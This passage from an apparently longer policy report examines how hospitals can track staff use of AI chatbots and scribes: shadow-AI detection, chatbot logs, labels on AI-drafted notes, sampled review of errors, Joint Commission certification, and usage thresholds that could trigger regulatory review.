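| Incident reports | Problems that someone noticed and linked to AI | Most errors | The hospital, ECRI or, for devices, FDA |
| Developer's analysis of conversations | What people ask, and on what scale | What happened to the patient | The developer |

### Logs and inventories

A network log can show that a hospital computer connected to an AI service, but usually not what the user asked, because the traffic is encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that network monitoring also misses laptops outside the organisation's network and models that run entirely on one machine. A software inventory lists installed products, so it misses a short script that an employee or an AI agent wrote. AI features inside existing business software are also hard to audit, as *From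 Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) notes of other industries.

Canale and Soulis built a detector that checks Windows computers every hour for AI agents. It combines several clues, such as which AI service a program contacts and what software is installed. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and a set of ordinary programs, some of which behaved like agents. Two simpler detectors that used only behaviour flagged all the lookalikes. The new detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs, although it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test was too small to predict how the detector would perform across a hospital, and it cannot detect AI use on a nurse's phone.

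Logs from a hospital's own chatbot are much more informative, because they can include users' questions. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* (Black, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,503 conversations with a secure chatbot at Stanford Medicine Children's over about ten months. More than half concerned emails and documents, but in 5.9% users asked for medical knowledge. One user described a patient on three seizure medicines who had constipation and abdominal pain, and asked for possible diagnoses.

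The study counted 98% of users as non-clinicians, but this group included nurses, because the study defined clinicians as only staff who diagnose, treat and prescribe. Clinical questions from this group are therefore not necessarily alarming. The researchers analysed only the questions, so they could not tell how often the answers were wrong. Black and colleagues recommend dashboards that alert managers to unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in clinical questions from an administrative department.

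Managers can learn little from an approved chatbot's logs about the use of other tools. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 months of use at Boston Children's Hospital. Only 1,134 of about 15,800 employees, or 7%, ever used the hospital's chatbot. Some people who had signed up but used it little or not at all said they had another AI platform. A manager who looked only at the logs could conclude that hardly anyone at the hospital used AI, when some staff were using other tools.

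### The privacy cost of watching staff

Reading staff conversations with a chatbot exposes patients' information and the staff's own requests to more people. Users at Stanford asked for a joke, the price of Tesla stock and help with a baby shower game, and probably few of them expected a manager to read those requests. A hospital can reduce this exposure by removing names, counting types of question, and opening individual conversations only when there is a specific safety concern.

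Close monitoring, like a ban, could also push staff towards their own phones. Canale and Soulis report that in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI at work. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI's allure drives some users into the shadows* (2026), Asha Palmer, a compliance executive at the technology firm Skillsoft, warns against a culture in which employees feel they must hide their use. The same article describes a survey by Black Book Market Research in which 17% of frontline health workers who used generic AI tools sometimes or often entered information that identified patients. Monitoring does not make patients' information safer if it drives these workers off the hospital's network.

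None of these surveys tested whether monitoring makes people hide more of their AI use. Canale and Soulis designed their program to limit this risk. It does not read content or block anything, and when it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge. Their test involved no employees, so how people would respond to the notice is unknown.

### Labels and sampled review

A hospital's record system could mark every note that an approved AI tool drafts. The next doctor would know to check anything surprising, and the hospital could find the affected notes if the supplier later reported a fault. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, used a similar label in July 2026, when it put the words "AI generated" under the summary of a press release.

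Labels miss text that a doctor copies from a chatbot on her phone, unless she adds the label herself. Labeling also requires deciding how much AI text makes a note AI-drafted. In a pilot of an AI scribe at UC Davis Health in California, some physicians changed an average of 2% of the words in its drafts, while others changed as much as 69%. It would be simplest to label every note that began as an AI draft and record separately how much the doctor changed.

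An example shows how much labels help. Suppose a hospital writes 7,000 notes a week, AI drafts 700 of them (10%), and seven of those 700 (1%) still contain a serious error after a doctor has signed them. The hospital has time to review 50 notes.

| | 50 notes chosen from all 7,000 | 50 notes chosen from the 700 with AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted notes reviewed, on average | 5 | 50 |
| Serious AI errors found per week, on average | 0.05 | 0.5 |
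| Average time between errors found | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |

The calculation assumes that reviewers choose notes at random and recognise every serious error, that every AI-drafted note has a label, and that the error rate stays the same. If reviewers caught only half the errors, both intervals would double. Without labels, a reviewer who found an error might not know that AI had caused it.

Even the labelled review finds only one in 14 of the serious errors, so it is mainly useful for estimating the error rate and detecting changes in it. If an update doubled the rate to 2%, the reviewers would find about ten errors over ten weeks instead of five. An alarm set at ten errors would have a 54% chance of detecting the change in that time, and about a 3% chance of going off in ten weeks with no change. The unlabelled review would find, on average, about one error instead of 0.5, far too few to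 detect the change. The hospital would also need to review some notes written without AI, because doctors make mistakes too.

The UC Davis pilot gives some idea of real error rates. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes in two months and rated 356 of the drafts. Nineteen of the rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

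The example assumes that doctors fix about four out of five serious errors before signing, which would reduce the rate from 5.3% of drafts to 1% of signed notes. The pilot did not measure how many they fix. The supplier's data showed that physicians left 15% of notes entirely unedited, but they may still have read them, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts needed no correction. Because of technical problems with the supplier's data, UC Davis could get editing data for only 960 individual notes, so a hospital that wants to monitor editing should settle its access to such data in the contract.

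Although entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, the physicians completed a median of 11 of the roughly 20 drafts they had each agreed to rate. They rated drafts from their own visits, as did the clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. A doctor who was at the visit can notice what the draft left out, and omissions were the most common error at UC Davis. But she may judge her own notes leniently, and an independent reviewer would need a recording of the visit. Keeping recordings long enough for review creates another store of sensitive information.

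Hospitals could also use AI to search records for signs of harm, such as a sudden change of medicine after a bad reaction. This might find events that nobody reported, but it would not show whether AI had contributed to them unless the earlier notes were labelled to show AI use. Language models also make mistakes when searching records for harm.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

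The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that sets standards for AI in health care. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* lists seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure;
- patient privacy and transparency;
- data security;
- continued quality monitoring;
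- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- education and training.

The guidance advises hospitals to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork. It recommends reporting AI events through existing channels, such as patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports from many hospitals. The shared reports do not identify the hospital or the patient. The FDA's reporting system applies only when the AI is a regulated device.

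This advice is sensible for tools a hospital has chosen to buy, and the guidance defines a health AI tool broadly enough to include a chatbot that drafts clinical notes. But it contains no instruction to label AI-drafted notes or to look for tools that staff have brought in themselves.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. Hospitals pay for it, and it does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Certified organisations should keep a register of their AI products and track changes to them, but they decide which uses to include. William Walders, the commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that someone had asked him whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needed oversight. He thought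 not, but said it was up to the hospital. A hospital might also be able to leave out a chatbot it had bought for office work.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. According to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the assessor chose a tool from the health system's inventory, then asked for the supplier's contract, the tool's evaluation data and the risk assessment. The assessor also asked staff how they used the tool. This is a good way to check whether written policies affect daily work, but the assessor cannot pick a tool that is missing from the inventory. In an interview, a nurse might mention that she uses a chatbot on her phone, but she would have little reason to volunteer this.

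There is little evidence yet that hospitals follow the guidance. Hackensack Meridian completed the certification in three weeks, but it had been running its own AI governance for four years, so the certificate mostly recognised existing work. Its announcement gives no figures on errors found or prevented. Healthcare Dive reports that other health systems are preparing to apply. It also cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a more specialised scheme from the American College of Radiology, which will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

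### What developers can see

The developer of a popular chatbot can detect patterns of use that no hospital can. In January 2026, OpenAI released an analysis of anonymised ChatGPT messages. More than 5% of all messages concerned health care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. The same publication's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* adds that seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours, and that users in rural American communities sent nearly 600,000 health messages a week.

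OpenAI can sort messages by subject, time and rough location. A developer with this ability could also look for safety problems. If an update made a chatbot more likely to tell people with chest pain to rest at home, each hospital might see one or two of the patients and notice nothing unusual, but the developer could compare thousands of answers from before and after the update. It could also look for questions that seem to come from doctors, such as those that give a patient's age, blood results and current medicines in clinical shorthand.

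The developer seldom learns what happens after a conversation, and it cannot always see the conversation itself. Boston Children's Hospital reaches OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which does not keep the questions or answers, and stores them in its own encrypted database. This protects patients' privacy, but only the hospital can look for errors. When a doctor uses her personal account, the developer may have the conversation, but the hospital has no record of it.

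American developers also have a legal reason to avoid looking closely at medical use, since knowing about it can count as evidence that they intended it. OpenAI still published its figures on health use in *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, which presents that use as a benefit. A developer might be less willing to publish an analysis of its chatbot's dangerous answers.

### Could heavy use trigger a review?

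A regulator could require a review once a general-purpose chatbot passed a certain level of medical use, whatever its maker said it was for. Medical device law has no such threshold, but other laws do. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The threshold would have to count people or conversations, not the share of a product's use that is medical. A 10% threshold would exempt ChatGPT, because health care makes up a little over 5% of its messages, even though more than 230 million people ask it about health each week. The same threshold could cover a chatbot with 1,000 users if 150 of them asked about their symptoms.

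The type of question also matters. Americans send ChatGPT between 1.6 million and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, and answering these hardly requires a clinical trial. A better threshold would cover specific tasks that can cause serious harm, such as advising people whether to seek emergency care or recommending drug doses.

Such tasks are hard to count accurately. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are about chest pain, and an automated classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 900 real cases and 4,995 false ones, for a combined count nearly six times the true total. The developer could correct the estimate by having people check a sample, although the checkers may disagree with each other. When two staff members at Boston Children's sorted 100 colleagues' reasons for wanting the chatbot, they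 agreed only 63% of the time.

A threshold would also give developers a reason to undercount, so an outside auditor would need access to a sample of conversations, with identifying details removed. And the law would have to state that measuring medical use does not by itself prove medical intent. Otherwise, developers that looked for problems would be worse off than those that did not.

Once a chatbot crosses the threshold, regulators could require independent tests of its most common uses, repeated after major updates, and public reports of the results. They would not have to require a full device review for every medical question. FDA's idea of having makers review samples of real conversations would suit this, but it currently applies only to devices. The main objection is that any threshold lets smaller products cause harm until they grow. A small chatbot that gives dangerous advice to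 half its users could stay below the threshold for years, so regulators would still need a way to act on individual complaints.

A hospital could apply the same idea to its own chatbot without waiting for a new law. For example, it could require a test on past cases with known outcomes once staff ask the chatbot to suggest diagnoses more than 50 times a month. Stanford could have applied a rule like this, because its logs recorded the questions and the researchers could sort them by task. The count would miss questions that staff typed into their own phones.
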